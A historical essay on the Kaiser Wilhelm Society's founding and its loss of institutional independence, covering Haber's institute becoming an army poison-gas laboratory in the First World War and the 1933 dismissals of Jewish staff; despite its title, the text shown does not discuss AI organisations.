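# How elite research institutes lose and regain independence under wartime and state pressure: the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and AI research organisations

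## What was the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and how independent was it?

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society was Germany's leading research organisation in the first half of the twentieth century. Scientists, bankers, industrialists and Prussian officials set it up in Berlin in 1911 to run research institutes outside the universities, where scientists would have first-rate equipment and no duty to teach. Each Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had its own powerful director. By 1931 there were 32 institutes, and the Society produced fifteen Nobel Prize winners in all, including Albert Einstein, Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, according to the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*. The Max Planck Society succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society after the Second World War.

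The Kaiser Wilhelm Society was legally a private association, but in practice donors, the Prussian state and the Society's scientists shared power over it. Heim, Sachse and Walker call it a "hybrid public–private institution" in *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*. The initial balance of power among these groups is essential to understanding the Society's later losses of independence.

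### Harnack's memorandum

Since the founding of Berlin University in 1810, German science had rested on the idea that research and teaching belong together. By 1900 this arrangement was under strain. The chemist Emil Fischer and his allies wanted a national chemistry laboratory modelled on the state's physics institute in Berlin. Industry offered money, but the government had none to add and shelved the matter early in 1909. Meanwhile, Friedrich Althoff, the Prussian official in charge of academic affairs, had planned to turn crown land at Dahlem, on the edge of Berlin, into "a German Oxford", but little had been done when he died in 1908. According to *One Hundred Years at the Intersection of Chemistry and Physics* (James, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2011), the two projects came together because the university's centenary was approaching and Kaiser Wilhelm II needed a suitable gift. His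 civil cabinet asked Adolf Harnack, a theologian who directed the Royal Library, for a report.

Harnack delivered his memorandum in November 1909. He argued that whole disciplines no longer fitted into universities, because their apparatus cost too much or their problems were too advanced for students. Other countries had responded by building pure research institutes. The example that worried Germans most was Andrew Carnegie's institution in Washington, which he had endowed with ten million dollars, or about forty million marks. Germany was therefore falling behind in important fields, Harnack wrote, and this was a matter for the state because in an age of heightened nationalism "every result of scholarly research is stamped with a national seal". He proposed a set of new institutes, funded jointly by the state and wealthy private citizens.

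An official read the memorandum to the Kaiser word for word, and the Kaiser was delighted. Its appeal to national competition had clearly worked. But a patron who pays for research because it raises the nation's standing has some reason to expect that research to serve the nation when the government asks, though probably nobody in 1909 saw this as a drawback of the appeal.

Harnack also had to win over the universities and the Prussian Academy of Sciences. Between 1871 and 1910 student numbers at German universities rose by 267 percent and full professorships by only 45 percent, so the universities had strong claims on any spare money. Harnack presented the new institutes as the missing piece of a plan by Wilhelm von Humboldt, the revered founder of Berlin University. The historian Laitko (2015), in *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen*, finds that Humboldt's text describes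 much more modest "auxiliary institutes". These were "lifeless" facilities, such as an anatomical theatre, which the academy and the university would share under state supervision, and they had no research programmes of their own. Laitko calls Harnack's reading a useful legend. If that is right, the self-directing research institute was new in Prussia and had no century of custom to protect its independence.

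### The money and the constitution

The Kaiser announced the plan at the centenary on 11 October 1910 and reported that donors had already pledged about 10 million marks. Prussian officials had found these donors by compiling regional lists of the richest citizens from the tax rolls. Senior administrators then called on the people listed, a process one official in Düsseldorf jokingly compared to a hunt.

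*Wissenschaftsförderung im Deutschen Kaiserreich* (Adam, 2015) stresses how unusual the founding of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was. Germany had a long tradition of associations that funded museums and scholarships, but citizens normally started them without the state. For the Society, the whole Prussian administration recruited members. The industrialist Walther Rathenau suggested a broad membership at 50 to 100 marks a year, but the organisers rejected the idea and set a joining fee of 20,000 marks, plus annual dues. Of the 175 Prussian donors, 140 were millionaires. Landowners and army officers, the traditional elites of the Prussian state, gave almost nothing.

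The other donors gave partly for honours and access to the court. Seventeen of the 37 Prussian bankers among the donors were Jewish, and some historians have read their gifts as an attempt to buy acceptance. Adam is more persuaded by historians who point out that men like the coal merchant Eduard Arnhold were already well established, and that a man known at court for his generosity could hardly refuse an official appeal. Another likely motive was the hope that Jewish scientists could lead institutes in the new Society, as they could not at Berlin University. On any of these readings, the private money was not entirely separate from the state.

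Seventy-nine donors met in Berlin on 11 January 1911 to found the Society. (The Max Planck Society counts 83 voting members.) The Prussian Minister of Culture, August von Trott zu Solz, chaired the meeting, which drafted a constitution and chose ten members of a senate, the Society's chief governing body. The Kaiser could appoint another ten. On paper, then, neither the donors nor the Kaiser chose a majority of the senate. Two weeks later the senate elected Harnack president, and he served unpaid alongside his state duties.

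The state paid the institute directors' salaries, but historians disagree about how much else it covered. James and colleagues write that it committed itself to paying the new institutes' operating expenses and their scholars' salaries. Adam writes that Prussia gave the building land free and paid the directors, while the Society covered construction and running costs from its own funds. Harnack had asked for an equal split, but the finance ministry refused because it feared an open-ended bill. The Society's financial records seem to support Adam's version as the general rule, since it took in 2.7 million marks in 1913/14 and spent 800,000. The physical chemistry institute had a more generous arrangement with Prussia, which may explain the broader description by James and colleagues.

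Harnack wanted the state to help fund the Society. He wrote to Trott zu Solz in January 1910 that state support would spare it "the risk of dependence upon clique and capital". A research organisation funded only by bankers and steelmakers would end up doing what they wanted. A second patron gives it someone to turn to when the first becomes too demanding. This design was sensible, and the worry about donors was justified, as the next case shows. But it works only if the two patrons want different things. Harnack's scheme offered no protection when the state, the donors and the scientists all wanted the same thing, as they are likely to in a war.

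### Koppel's gift

Leopold Koppel was a banker, one of the richest men in Berlin, and chairman of the Auergesellschaft, a company that had made its fortune in gas lighting. In 1910 he offered to pay for an institute of physical chemistry, on the condition that the state contribute to the operating costs and that Fritz Haber be the director.

Haber was a professor in Karlsruhe who had just worked out how to make ammonia, which is used in artificial fertiliser and explosives, from nitrogen and hydrogen. He had been a consultant to the Auergesellschaft since 1908 and had turned down a full-time post there. According to James and colleagues, Koppel hoped the directorship would tie Haber more closely to his business. The Ministry of Culture and the chemists' own association both preferred the Berlin physical chemist Walther Nernst, and Koppel secured Haber's appointment only after Nernst withdrew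 that autumn.

Koppel gave the institute 700,000 marks for building and equipment, another 300,000 when costs overran, and 35,000 a year for ten years towards running expenses. In return he received, among other things, an exemption from the gift tax and a personal introduction to the Kaiser. The institute carried the Kaiser Wilhelm name, but the Society did not administer it. The board of Koppel's foundation was its legal governing body, and the Society's annual reports listed the institute separately until 1923.

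So one donor, Koppel, decided both that Germany would have this institute and who would run it, against the responsible ministry's first preference. Harnack had described this danger. But Koppel did not get control over the daily work, because of the terms Haber secured before he accepted.

### What the Harnack principle puts in one person's hands

Haber asked for lifelong tenure as a Prussian civil servant, a salary of 15,000 marks, and full freedom to choose his projects, apparatus and staff. He helped draft the institute's charter, and told a colleague that he had "grave misgivings" about letting a committee of fellow scientists interfere. The charter still provided for a twelve-member scientific advisory board, but the board had little influence in practice.

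Later generations called this kind of arrangement the Harnack principle, which meant finding an outstanding scientist, building an institute around that person, and leaving the person alone. The idea goes back to a 1928 speech in which Harnack said that "the Society chooses a director and builds an institute around him". Max Planck, the physicist who succeeded Harnack as president, put it more strongly in 1932, when he said that the director was the soul of the institute and acted, within the statutes and the budget, as "master in the house".

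Laitko reports that the label "principle" became standard only decades later, and that the historian Rudolf Vierhaus proposed retiring it in 1989 because nobody could define it strictly. Pure cases, in which the Society or its successor founded an institute for a person without first settling its field, were rare, though Einstein's physics institute was one. Planners normally discussed a promising field first and then asked whether a first-rate scientist was available to lead it.

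The formula does, however, describe power inside an institute well. It gives formal authority to a scientist who has already earned authority by reputation. A decent argument for this is that research at the edge of knowledge is hard to specify in advance, so a funder can either demand plans that mean little or trust someone. But the institute's independence then depends largely on one person. The institute is well placed to resist outside pressure if its director does, but staff have few formal means of stopping a director who is eager to help. The society gained a Scientific Council in 1929, but according to the Max Planck Society's *Adolf von Harnack*, the council gave directors more influence with the president.

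### Six decisions

Independence here means an institute's power to decide six things for itself: its research agenda, its funding, its directors, its staff, what it publishes, and how others use its results. Haber's institute is the best early test case because James and colleagues describe its charter in some detail.

The director set the research agenda. The charter made him "completely free in the exercise of his scientific activities", within the budget. Haber used this freedom and, by his own admission, jumped between fields. But the Kaiser could influence research without changing the charter, simply by making a request. In the summer of 1912 he saw the effects of a methane explosion in a coal mine, and at the opening of the first institutes that October he asked German chemists for a better gas detector. Haber and an assistant devoted themselves to the problem over the following year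 and produced a whistle that changed pitch in methane. The director of the chemistry institute next door worked on a rival device.

Staff were also the director's business. He alone appointed scientific coworkers, without reference to Koppel's foundation, the Society's donors or the political authorities.

Researchers seem to have been equally free to publish in peacetime. One of Haber's complaints about working with the chemical company BASF on ammonia was that the contract restricted full and immediate publication. In Berlin he published a series of papers on the same subject.

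Koppel, the ministry and the chemists' association contested the choice of director among themselves. The institute did not yet exist, so it played no part. Once in office, a director was hard to remove because he had a civil servant's tenure for life, but this protection depended on the state's willingness to follow its own civil service law.

Private interests could use research results from the start. Haber's terms allowed him to advise companies and take out patents, with a third of the proceeds going to the institute. He signed the rights to the methane whistle over to Koppel's Auergesellschaft.

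Funding was the weakest of the six. The director could spend the budget as he judged best, but Koppel's foundation and the Prussian state set it. A small board with executive authority oversaw the institute. Haber sat on it without a vote. The other members were Koppel, the head of the Kaiser's civil cabinet and two men from the Ministry of Culture, so officials outnumbered the donor three to one. James and colleagues credit the board with safeguarding the institute's independence, but its membership suggests that this protection was limited.

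An institute of 1911 was therefore about as free as any laboratory in its daily work, but it depended heavily on others for everything it needed to stay open.

### Force, consent and neutrality

Capture here means that an outside body, such as an army or a ministry, in effect makes the six decisions. It can happen by force, as when the German Army Ordnance Office took command of large parts of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in 1940. It can also happen by consent, when the people in charge hand the decisions over or offer to make them as the outside body would wish. The standard example is Haber's turn to military research in the first year of the First World War. Many cases mix the two. In 1937, for example, the Society's own senate voted to adopt statutes that a National Socialist ministry had written.

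An institute can do a favour for a powerful patron and remain independent. A practical test is whether it could still reverse the decision. Haber could have stopped work on the methane whistle at any point and carried on as before.

Capture by coercion and capture by consent call for different defences. Private legal status, a secure endowment and tenure for directors make it harder to impose something on an unwilling institute, but they don't restrain a willing one. The Harnack principle may even make consent easier to obtain, since an army that wants an institute's help has to persuade only its director.

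Independence also differs from neutrality, because an institute that makes its own decisions can still take a side. It can hold all six powers and use them to develop weapons. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals and artists, including Harnack, Planck and Haber, signed a public appeal denying that the German army had committed atrocities in Belgium.

Scientists of the period often missed the difference or chose to ignore it. Heim and colleagues use the phrase "apolitical ideology of science" for the habit of acting politically while describing one's work as a pure search for truth. They prefer the term "cooperation" with the National Socialist regime to "collaboration", which might suggest that science and politics were on opposite sides. Overall, they find that the Society defended its institutional autonomy after 1933 but was still an integral part of the regime's system of domination,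 which makes it harder to treat autonomy as a safeguard in itself.

### From 1911 to 1948

Harnack had brought in the state as a counterweight to private capital, but this financial balance lasted little more than a decade. The Society kept its endowment in government bonds, as the rules for charitable capital required, and during the First World War it put nearly 10 million marks, almost half of its capital, into war loans. Inflation and the government's later write-down of those loans destroyed most of its capital. At the start of 1924 the Society's total assets were about 400,000 marks, against 10.5 million in 1914. Subsidies from Prussia and the national government filled the gap. By Adam's figures, they rose from about 1 million marks in 1924/25 to 4.4 million in 1929/30, when the rebuilt endowment earned less than 250,000.

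| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1911 | Donors found the Society in Berlin; Harnack becomes president. |
| 1912 | The first two institutes, for chemistry and physical chemistry, open in Dahlem. |
| 1914 | War begins; Haber turns his institute to military research. |
| 1918–1921 | The Kaiser abdicates. The Society keeps his name but removes him as patron from its statutes in 1921. |
| 1923 | Koppel's annual payments end, and Haber's institute joins the Society fully. |
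| 1930 | Max Planck succeeds Harnack. |
| 1933 | The National Socialists take power; the Society begins to dismiss Jewish staff. |
| 1937 | New statutes give the responsible minister wide powers to intervene. |
| 1940 | The Army Ordnance Office takes command of much of the physics institute. |
| 1945 | Germany surrenders, and the Allies begin to reorganise German research. |
| 1946 | The Max Planck Society starts in the British zone of occupation. |
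| 1948 | The Max Planck Society starts again, now for the British and American zones. |

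## How did Haber's institute become a poison gas laboratory?

Haber volunteered for military service at the start of August 1914. When Harnack called the Society's directors together on 12 August to discuss how the war would affect their work, Haber was already busy with military matters and sent his deputy, Gerhard Just. Haber was soon advising the War Ministry on raw materials, and he set his institute to work on them too.

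### From scarce materials to chlorine

Germany depended on Chilean saltpetre for both fertiliser and explosives, and the British blockade threatened to cut off the supply. Haber's ammonia process offered a replacement. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) repeats the common view that without the process, the German army would have run out of munitions in 1915.

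Other materials were also short, so in the first months of the war the institute looked for substitutes. Just and the physical chemist Otto Sackur measured freezing and boiling points and showed that xylene mixed with certain fractions of crude oil could replace toluene as an engine antifreeze. This freed about 400 tons of toluene a month for TNT and other explosives. The work was ordinary physical chemistry, and probably nobody at the institute saw it as a change of purpose.

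The army was meanwhile looking for chemicals that would drive soldiers out of trenches. Its first committee for this work included Walther Nernst but not Haber, and the committee's first products failed. A sneezing powder had no effect on the Western Front, and a tear gas hardly evaporated in the winter cold near Lodz. Haber, Just and Sackur tried to improve the tear gas shell with cacodyl chloride, which could serve as both irritant and propellant. On 17 December 1914 it exploded in the laboratory, shortly after Haber had left the room. The blast killed Sackur, and Just lost his right hand.

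The institute then dropped cacodyl chloride and did little more work on explosives. Sometime in the first half of 1915, Haber redirected its work to poison gas, though the surviving records don't show exactly when or how.

By then Haber had joined the army's committee. Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the Supreme Army Command, had decided to try lethal chemicals, and Haber proposed chlorine. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it would sink into trenches and dugouts. The chemical industry already produced it and could ship it in ordinary gas cylinders. Haber preferred to fire it in artillery shells, but the army wanted to save ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

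Szöllösi-Janze argues in *The Scientist as Expert* (2017) that Haber contributed mainly as a go-between. He could talk to generals, industrialists and chemists in their own terms, which no German institution could yet do. Haber said in 1918 that before the war the general and the scholar had lived in the same house and greeted each other politely, but had no "internal connection".

Many senior officers found gas distasteful and doubted that it would work. A trial near Cologne in January 1915 proved too dangerous to finish, so the Supreme Army Command decided to test the method in battle. Haber joined the staff of the gas unit's commander and urged the army to fill many of the unit's officer posts with scientists. The physicists James Franck and Gustav Hertz and the chemist Otto Hahn served in it.

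The unit abandoned seven attempts to release the gas because of the wind. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, it released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along about 6 km of front. Friedrich and James give casualties of about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, but James and colleagues earlier gave 350 dead and 7,000 poisoned. The Allied line broke, but the Germans had too few reserves in place to exploit the gap. The Kaiser promoted Haber from staff sergeant to captain.

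Ten days later Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, one of the first German women with a doctorate in chemistry, took her own life. Some recent writers see her death as a protest against gas warfare. James and colleagues find no clear support for this in the sources and point to the long breakdown of the marriage.

### When the army took over

At the time of Ypres the institute was almost empty because its staff had left for war service. Defensive work filled it again. At the end of April 1915 the Supreme Army Command told Haber to develop protection against gas, and he set up a department to design and test masks. Richard Willstätter, at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry next door, worked on the filters. The winning mask design came from Koppel's Auergesellschaft. By the end of January 1916 every unit on the Western Front had masks.

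The institute moved from defensive to offensive research without a clear break. A filter works only against particular poisons, so its designers had to know what the enemy might use next. In November 1915 Friedrich Kerschbaum, Haber's former adjutant, opened a department that studied enemy gases and developed new ones. Knowledge of filters was also useful for attack. Haber later introduced a method of shelling that began with irritants no mask could stop, followed by lethal phosgene or mustard gas once soldiers had torn off their masks.

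Over half of the institute's spending in 1915 was for military purposes. Historians disagree about when it came under military command. The Max Planck Society's *Science in the First World War* states that the institute reported directly to the Supreme Army Command from 1916, and Szöllösi-Janze also dates military command to that year. Friedrich and James date it to the beginning of 1917. Most of the disagreement disappears if control of the institute's money is distinguished from formal authority over it.

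On 31 January 1916 Haber wrote to the Prussian education minister about a War Ministry proposal to convert "the whole operation of the institute" to a military one. The institute would keep its name, and Haber and the peacetime staff would keep their positions, but the War Ministry would supervise it. From February the institute worked "almost exclusively" for the army, which paid all its costs, including ordinary running expenses. An army lieutenant, Alfred Glücksmann, managed the budget. In the autumn of 1916 the institute still officially belonged to the Society and Koppel's foundation. That November, according to the encyclopedia article *Haber, Fritz*, the War Ministry created a chemical section, A10. Early in 1917 this section took formal control of the institute.

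The army controlled the institute in practice from February 1916 and formally from early 1917. When the institute came under military command, its immediate military superior was its own director, Captain Haber, who headed section A10.

The institute grew quickly. In the autumn of 1916 it had five gas departments, 77 scientific staff and just over 100 support staff. By September 1917 it had about 1,500 employees, including roughly 150 scientists and engineers, in ten departments (nine or eleven by some counts). Most of the support staff were women. Szöllösi-Janze puts the budget at 50 times its peacetime level. Barracks and kennels for test animals covered the grounds, and the institute took over rooms in the neighbouring institutes for chemistry and biology, whose directors agreed to this, at least officially. Lise Meitner, a physicist at the chemistry institute, complained that Haber's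 people treated it "like conquered territory".

The army now made at least three of the six decisions that make up an institute's independence: it funded the institute, set the general direction of research and decided how to use the results. It also put the wartime staff on its own payroll. The Society and Koppel's foundation made what Friedrich and James call "muted complaints".

### Why did nobody stop it?

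Patriotism alone does not explain why Haber's institute became a poison gas laboratory. Haber wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germans saw it as "our ethical duty" to defeat their enemies, and the staff put up no noticeable resistance to the conversion. But as Szöllösi-Janze points out, almost all German scientists believed in the war, and most of them did much less for it. According to the Max Planck Society, most of the other Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes tried to carry on with their pre-war research. The physicist Max Born turned down every offer to work on gas and developed aircraft radios instead, so a scientist who wanted to serve had other ways to do it.

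Szöllösi-Janze thinks Haber's enjoyment of power mattered more. The best evidence is his remark in August 1933 that he had been "one of the mightiest men in Germany". The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann reported it in his memoirs, and Haber, who had resigned his post that year, had some reason to exaggerate. But the remark fits his behaviour, because he kept taking on more of the gas programme and gave up nearly all scholarly research to do so.

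A second explanation starts with the research programme. The historian Jeffrey Johnson, whom Friedrich and James quote, argues that Emil Fischer gave the Society's science two aims from the beginning: to study fundamental problems and to develop domestic substitutes for imported materials. On this view, "the logic of Ersatz" (substitution) led to munitions and then to gas. This describes the autumn of 1914 very well but is less convincing for later years. The chemistry institute next door was even closer to Fischer's programme, yet it contributed filters without becoming an army laboratory. The gas work also didn't depend much on the institute's own field, physical chemistry. Only one of the ten departments, which studied fine smoke particles, made central use of it. Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had made and studied all the important poisons before 1914.

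As director, Haber had a charter that let him choose projects and staff without asking anyone. The Society did not administer his institute and had no practical means of stopping him. Koppel's foundation was the legal governing body, but Koppel's company was making the masks, which may help to explain why the foundation's complaints were muted. The Prussian officials on the institute's board could perhaps have objected, but their own government wanted the gas. Those who might have overruled Haber agreed with him, or at least didn't object strongly.

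Britain and France set up gas research without Haber. Britain had a chemical subcommittee in its Ministry of Munitions by May 1915 and opened a testing ground at Porton Down in March 1916. France centralised its research in laboratories near Paris, under its War Ministry, in June 1915. Friedrich and James find that Germany was exceptional mainly in how much of the work it concentrated in one institute. This suggests that the German army would have had a gas programme in any case, and that Haber's freedom as director explains why it was at Dahlem. A reluctant director might have kept the institute out of it, though the War Ministry could have looked for a more willing one.

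### Haber's case for gas

Haber never regretted his part in gas warfare. After the war he defended it in lectures to army officers and to a parliamentary committee. He argued that artillery and machine guns had killed enormous numbers of men in the trenches without ending the stalemate. In his view all modern weapons, even those designed to kill, succeed mainly by breaking the enemy's nerve. He thought soldiers get used to shellfire because it is always the same. In a speech that the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* dates to November 1920, he told officers that each new gas affects the nose and mouth differently and so tests morale again. He called gas "humane" because he believed it could force an army to give up, which would shorten the war and save lives.

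Others agreed with him, including some on the Allied side. Benedict Crowell, the American Assistant Secretary of War, reported that gas caused 20 to 30 percent of American battle casualties in 1918, but that only 3 or 4 percent of gas casualties died once armies had masks and other protection. This is probably the best evidence for calling gas humane, but it also weakens the rest of Haber's argument, because an army with good masks is much less likely to collapse under a gas attack.

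According to his biographer, Haber believed gas would shorten the war only if the war ended before the enemy developed protection and weapons of its own. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that using mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year.

Less than 24 hours after the attack at Ypres, the British commander, Sir John French, telegraphed London to ask for similar weapons, and British troops released chlorine at Loos that September. By Haber's own standard, then, the case for gas as a way to end the war had failed by the autumn of 1915. Most of his institute's expansion came after that, when the better argument for the work was that Germany couldn't risk falling behind in an arms race it had done much to start. When the Germans introduced mustard gas in July 1917, British chemists identified it within days, and the French were producing it a year later.

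Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 soldiers killed and 1.3 million injured by gas on all sides. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, gives an estimate of 300,000 dead but doubts that anyone can know the true number. Many shells contained both poison and explosive, some victims died years later, and the records for the eastern and southern fronts are poor. It is hard to argue that gas saved enough lives to offset even the lower death toll, because there is little sign that it shortened the war. Friedrich and James attribute the end of the war to Germany's economic collapse.

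Haber also argued that the attack at Ypres was legal because the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases, and the gas at Ypres came from cylinders. Later German shells contained explosive as well as gas, and he argued that the ban covered only shells filled with poison alone. He added, correctly, that the French had fired grenades containing an irritant chemical in August 1914, and said that the law was in any case Falkenhayn's responsibility. But the 1907 convention banned "poison or poisoned weapons" in general, and Schummer concludes that the chlorine attack clearly violated it. Schummer also notes that neither convention made an exception for retaliation, so the Allies broke the law too.

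Schummer goes further and argues that weapons research is always wrong, because knowledge of a weapon spreads and its inventors share responsibility for every later use by anyone. Many people would reject so broad a rule, especially for a country under attack. But Haber's argument has a problem even without that rule, because it relied on a quick victory that he had no good way of securing.

### Back to civilian science

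*Zur Geschichte des Kaiser-Wilhelm-Instituts für physikalische Chemie und Elektrochemie* (1991) describes a 1916 plan to make the institute the army's centre for gas warfare in peacetime as well. Germany's defeat ended the plan, and the Treaty of Versailles then prohibited German work on chemical weapons.

The new Demobilisation Office put Haber in charge of its chemistry division, which dismantled the gas factories. In February 1919 he turned back to his institute and appointed several wartime colleagues to lead civilian departments, including Franck in physics and Herbert Freundlich in colloid chemistry. They refitted the laboratories with war surplus equipment.

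In the summer of 1919 Haber appeared on an unofficial list of alleged war criminals, and he went to Switzerland for three months. The Allies questioned him on his return but never charged him. The head of the British investigation, Harold Hartley, had studied under Willstätter and was quite friendly to the institute's staff. Friedrich (2019), in *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*, writes that the moral outrage over Ypres was immediate but brief. In the autumn of 1919 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Haber the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for ammonia synthesis.

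Allied inspections continued until 1923. Early in 1920 Haber closed the department of zoology and pharmacology, whose research had grown directly out of the gas work. By the spring of 1921 the institute was down to 21 active researchers, not counting its two department heads, students and unpaid guests. That was still more than twice its size in 1913.

Money was now the main problem. In 1920/21 the institute spent 877,000 marks and took in 386,000, and then inflation got much worse. An official at the Interior Ministry suggested that the institute could join the Society fully, come directly under the national government, or keep drawing on emergency funds. Haber was reluctant to give up its separate status, but limits on the national budget left the Society as the only realistic choice. In December 1922 Prussia and the national government split 6 million marks of the deficit between them.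 The institute had remained legally separate from the Society when the army took it over, but inflation ended that separation within a few years.

Haber looked for other patrons too. In 1920 he helped to found the Emergency Association of German Science, a national funding body, and insisted that scientists elect the panels that awarded its grants. Members of his institute received more than two dozen grants from it between 1922 and 1932. A Japanese industrialist, Hajimé Hoshi, paid for a special programme that Haber chaired, and the Rockefeller Foundation bought equipment in 1928 and 1932. Two companies financed a secretive attempt to extract gold from seawater, which Haber hoped would pay Germany's war reparations. After four research voyages, his team found that seawater contained far too little gold. The project was civilian, but Haber had again chosen his research to suit the state's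 needs, even in peacetime.

Foreign contacts took longer to recover. The International Research Council excluded German scientists, and few visitors came from the former enemy countries before 1925. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whose country had been neutral, held a seminar at the institute in 1920 for scientists below the rank of professor. Later in the decade, Americans came on fellowships and Japanese researchers on travel grants. Susanne Kiewitz of the Max Planck Society credits Haber with leading the effort to bring German chemists back into the international community.

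By the early 1930s the institute again chose its own research and published freely, with 70 articles in 1928. But about three-quarters of its income came through the Society, and by 1932 the national government provided roughly 80 percent of the Society's state funding. The institute's new patrons were too small to replace that money if the government made demands.

### Secret work in the 1920s

Military gas research continued in Germany, and Haber helped organise it. When he closed the zoology and pharmacology department in 1920, he arranged for some of its staff to move to the Biological Reich Institute for Agriculture and Forestry, where they worked on pest control. They took valuable equipment with them. James and colleagues present the closure as a way to distance Dahlem from weapons research.

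Szöllösi-Janze finds that Haber had planned since the last phase of the war to continue gas research under cover of pest control, partly to protect his institute from closure. He then arranged for the Reichswehr, the post-war German army, to secretly transfer considerable funds to a laboratory at the agricultural institute. The laboratory developed and tested gases for both pest control and military use.

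The two accounts are compatible, because Haber's institute had returned to civilian science while Haber still worked with the army outside it. James and colleagues find no attempt by Haber to restart poison gas research at Dahlem, but they say he clearly helped to get around the treaty elsewhere. One of his contacts was Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemical manufacturer who carried out projects with the Reichswehr between 1922 and 1926.

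Scientists in this pest control network also developed Zyklon B, a cyanide product for killing insects. About twenty years later, the SS used it to murder people in the extermination camps, which Haber had not foreseen. Ferdinand Flury, who had tested gases on animals at Dahlem during the First World War, moved to Würzburg in 1920 and continued his research on chemical weapons. He later advised the National Socialist government on poison gas, and lost all his academic posts in 1945 as a result.

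## How did the Society lose control of its staff and directors after 1933?

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. At first few people in the Society saw much cause for concern, but in February Haber wrote to Willstätter of "a feeling of disquiet with regards to the future".

The Society was an obvious target for the new government. Jewish donors had provided a significant share of its capital, many of its senators were Jewish, and Jewish scientists had built careers in its institutes. The physicist Philipp Lenard, a long-standing National Socialist, wanted to get rid of what he called "this entirely Jewish affair".

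Early in 1933 the Army Ordnance Office was preparing a secret central institute for chemical weapons. The office already funded secret poison gas research by Gerhart Jander, a Göttingen chemist, and two ministries supported his move to Berlin. Haber did not object to such an institute, but he wanted it kept away from his own. He recommended a gas plant at Breloh, well outside Berlin, and then apparently a disused hygiene institute in Dahlem. After an inspection on 11 April, Jander suspected that Haber had offered these small, unsuitable rooms only to keep the army out of better ones.

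### The Civil Service Law

By then the government could intervene more directly through the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, issued on 7 April 1933. The law forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent", in practice those with Jewish ancestry, into retirement. It also allowed the state to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty. Until 1935 it exempted people who had entered state service before the First World War, front-line veterans, and those whose father or son had died in the war.

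Because the Society was a private association, the law applied only to staff at institutes that received more than half of their money from the state. The authorities treated these institutes like universities.

This protection was fragile because a fall in private donations could end it. Suppose an institute receives 45 units of money from the state and 55 from private donors. The state's share is 45 percent, so the law does not apply. If the donors have a bad year and give only 35, the state's share of the total rises to 56 percent and the law applies, though the state pays no more than before. The institute's Jewish staff lose their protection, and the donors may not have considered this effect when they gave less.

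The Society as a whole had also already become more dependent on public funding. Partly estimated figures in the historian Rüdiger Hachtmann's *Die Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft 1933 bis 1945* put its income at 8.0 million marks in 1930 and 5.5 million in 1931. Public funding fell from about 4.7 million to 3.6 million, but its share of the total rose from 59 to 67 percent because other income fell even faster in the Depression. In 1933 the share was still about 65 percent. These are averages, and the law applied to each institute separately, but the Depression may well have pushed some institutes over the law's threshold for public funding.

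Haber's institute was above that threshold. On 27 April the General Administration sent all the institutes questionnaires about their members' descent and political allegiance, and used the answers to decide whom to dismiss. James and colleagues count 126 dismissals across the Society, about 11 percent of its staff. They estimate that German universities lost about a third of their faculty on average, but the comparison is rough because the Society's figure also includes secretaries and laboratory assistants.

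The losses varied widely between institutes. Heim and colleagues point out that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Breeding Research had no Jewish scientists to dismiss because it had never hired any. Haber's institute, which had the highest share of "non-Aryan" permanent scientists in the Society, suffered most. James and colleagues list 29 people, including guests and a doctoral student, who had to leave the institute on racial grounds in 1933 and 1934.

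### The reasoning behind self-coordination

On 21 April Johannes Achelis, the personnel officer at the Prussian Ministry of Culture, threatened to put a state commissioner in charge of the Society unless Haber's institute fundamentally changed its staff by the end of the Easter break. In a memo, he described quick dismissals as the only way "to keep leading intellectuals, should they be Jewish".

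The General Administration gave in and pressed Haber to do the same. Its head, the lawyer Friedrich Glum, called this policy "self-coordination". The Society would apply the law strictly to junior and middle-ranking staff in the hope that the ministry would let it keep its most eminent Jewish scientists. It would also meet other demands before they became orders, so that the government would have no reason to send a commissioner and the Society could go on choosing its directors and running its own affairs.

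The Society gave up the junior staff quickly. On 9 July the General Administration told Haber to dismiss seven more colleagues before the summer break. He asked for hardship exemptions, with almost no success. His secretary, Rita Cracauer, had lost a brother in the war, but the law exempted only those who had lost a father or a son. Another secretary, Irene Sackur, was the daughter of the chemist who had died in the institute's 1914 explosion. She stayed a little longer but had to leave that autumn after somebody denounced her. Haber's institute used 10,000 marks from a fund in his name to help the dismissed staff.

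The next part of the plan, keeping the eminent scientists, failed almost at once. Haber and his two department heads, Herbert Freundlich and Michael Polanyi, were exempt as veterans and long-serving civil servants, so the Society could keep them without the ministry's permission. But they refused to stay while their colleagues left. On 21 April Freundlich and Polanyi asked to retire. On 30 April Haber asked to retire at the end of September, and wrote that he had always chosen colleagues by their qualifications and character and would not change now.

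Glum and Planck, then the Society's president, tried to change Haber's mind. They regretted losing him, but also feared that his open protest would harm the Society and that they would lose influence over a central institute. In May Planck raised the matter with Hitler. According to Planck's own account, published in 1947, he told Hitler that driving out scientists such as Haber would damage Germany, and that there were different types of Jews, "some useful to mankind and others worthless".

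In this argument, Planck conceded that the state could sort Jews by their value and asked only that it sort them more carefully. He probably thought this argument was the most likely to work, but it failed. Bernhard Rust, the Prussian Minister of Culture, attacked Haber's resignation in two speeches, and after that Haber could not have stayed even if he had wanted to.

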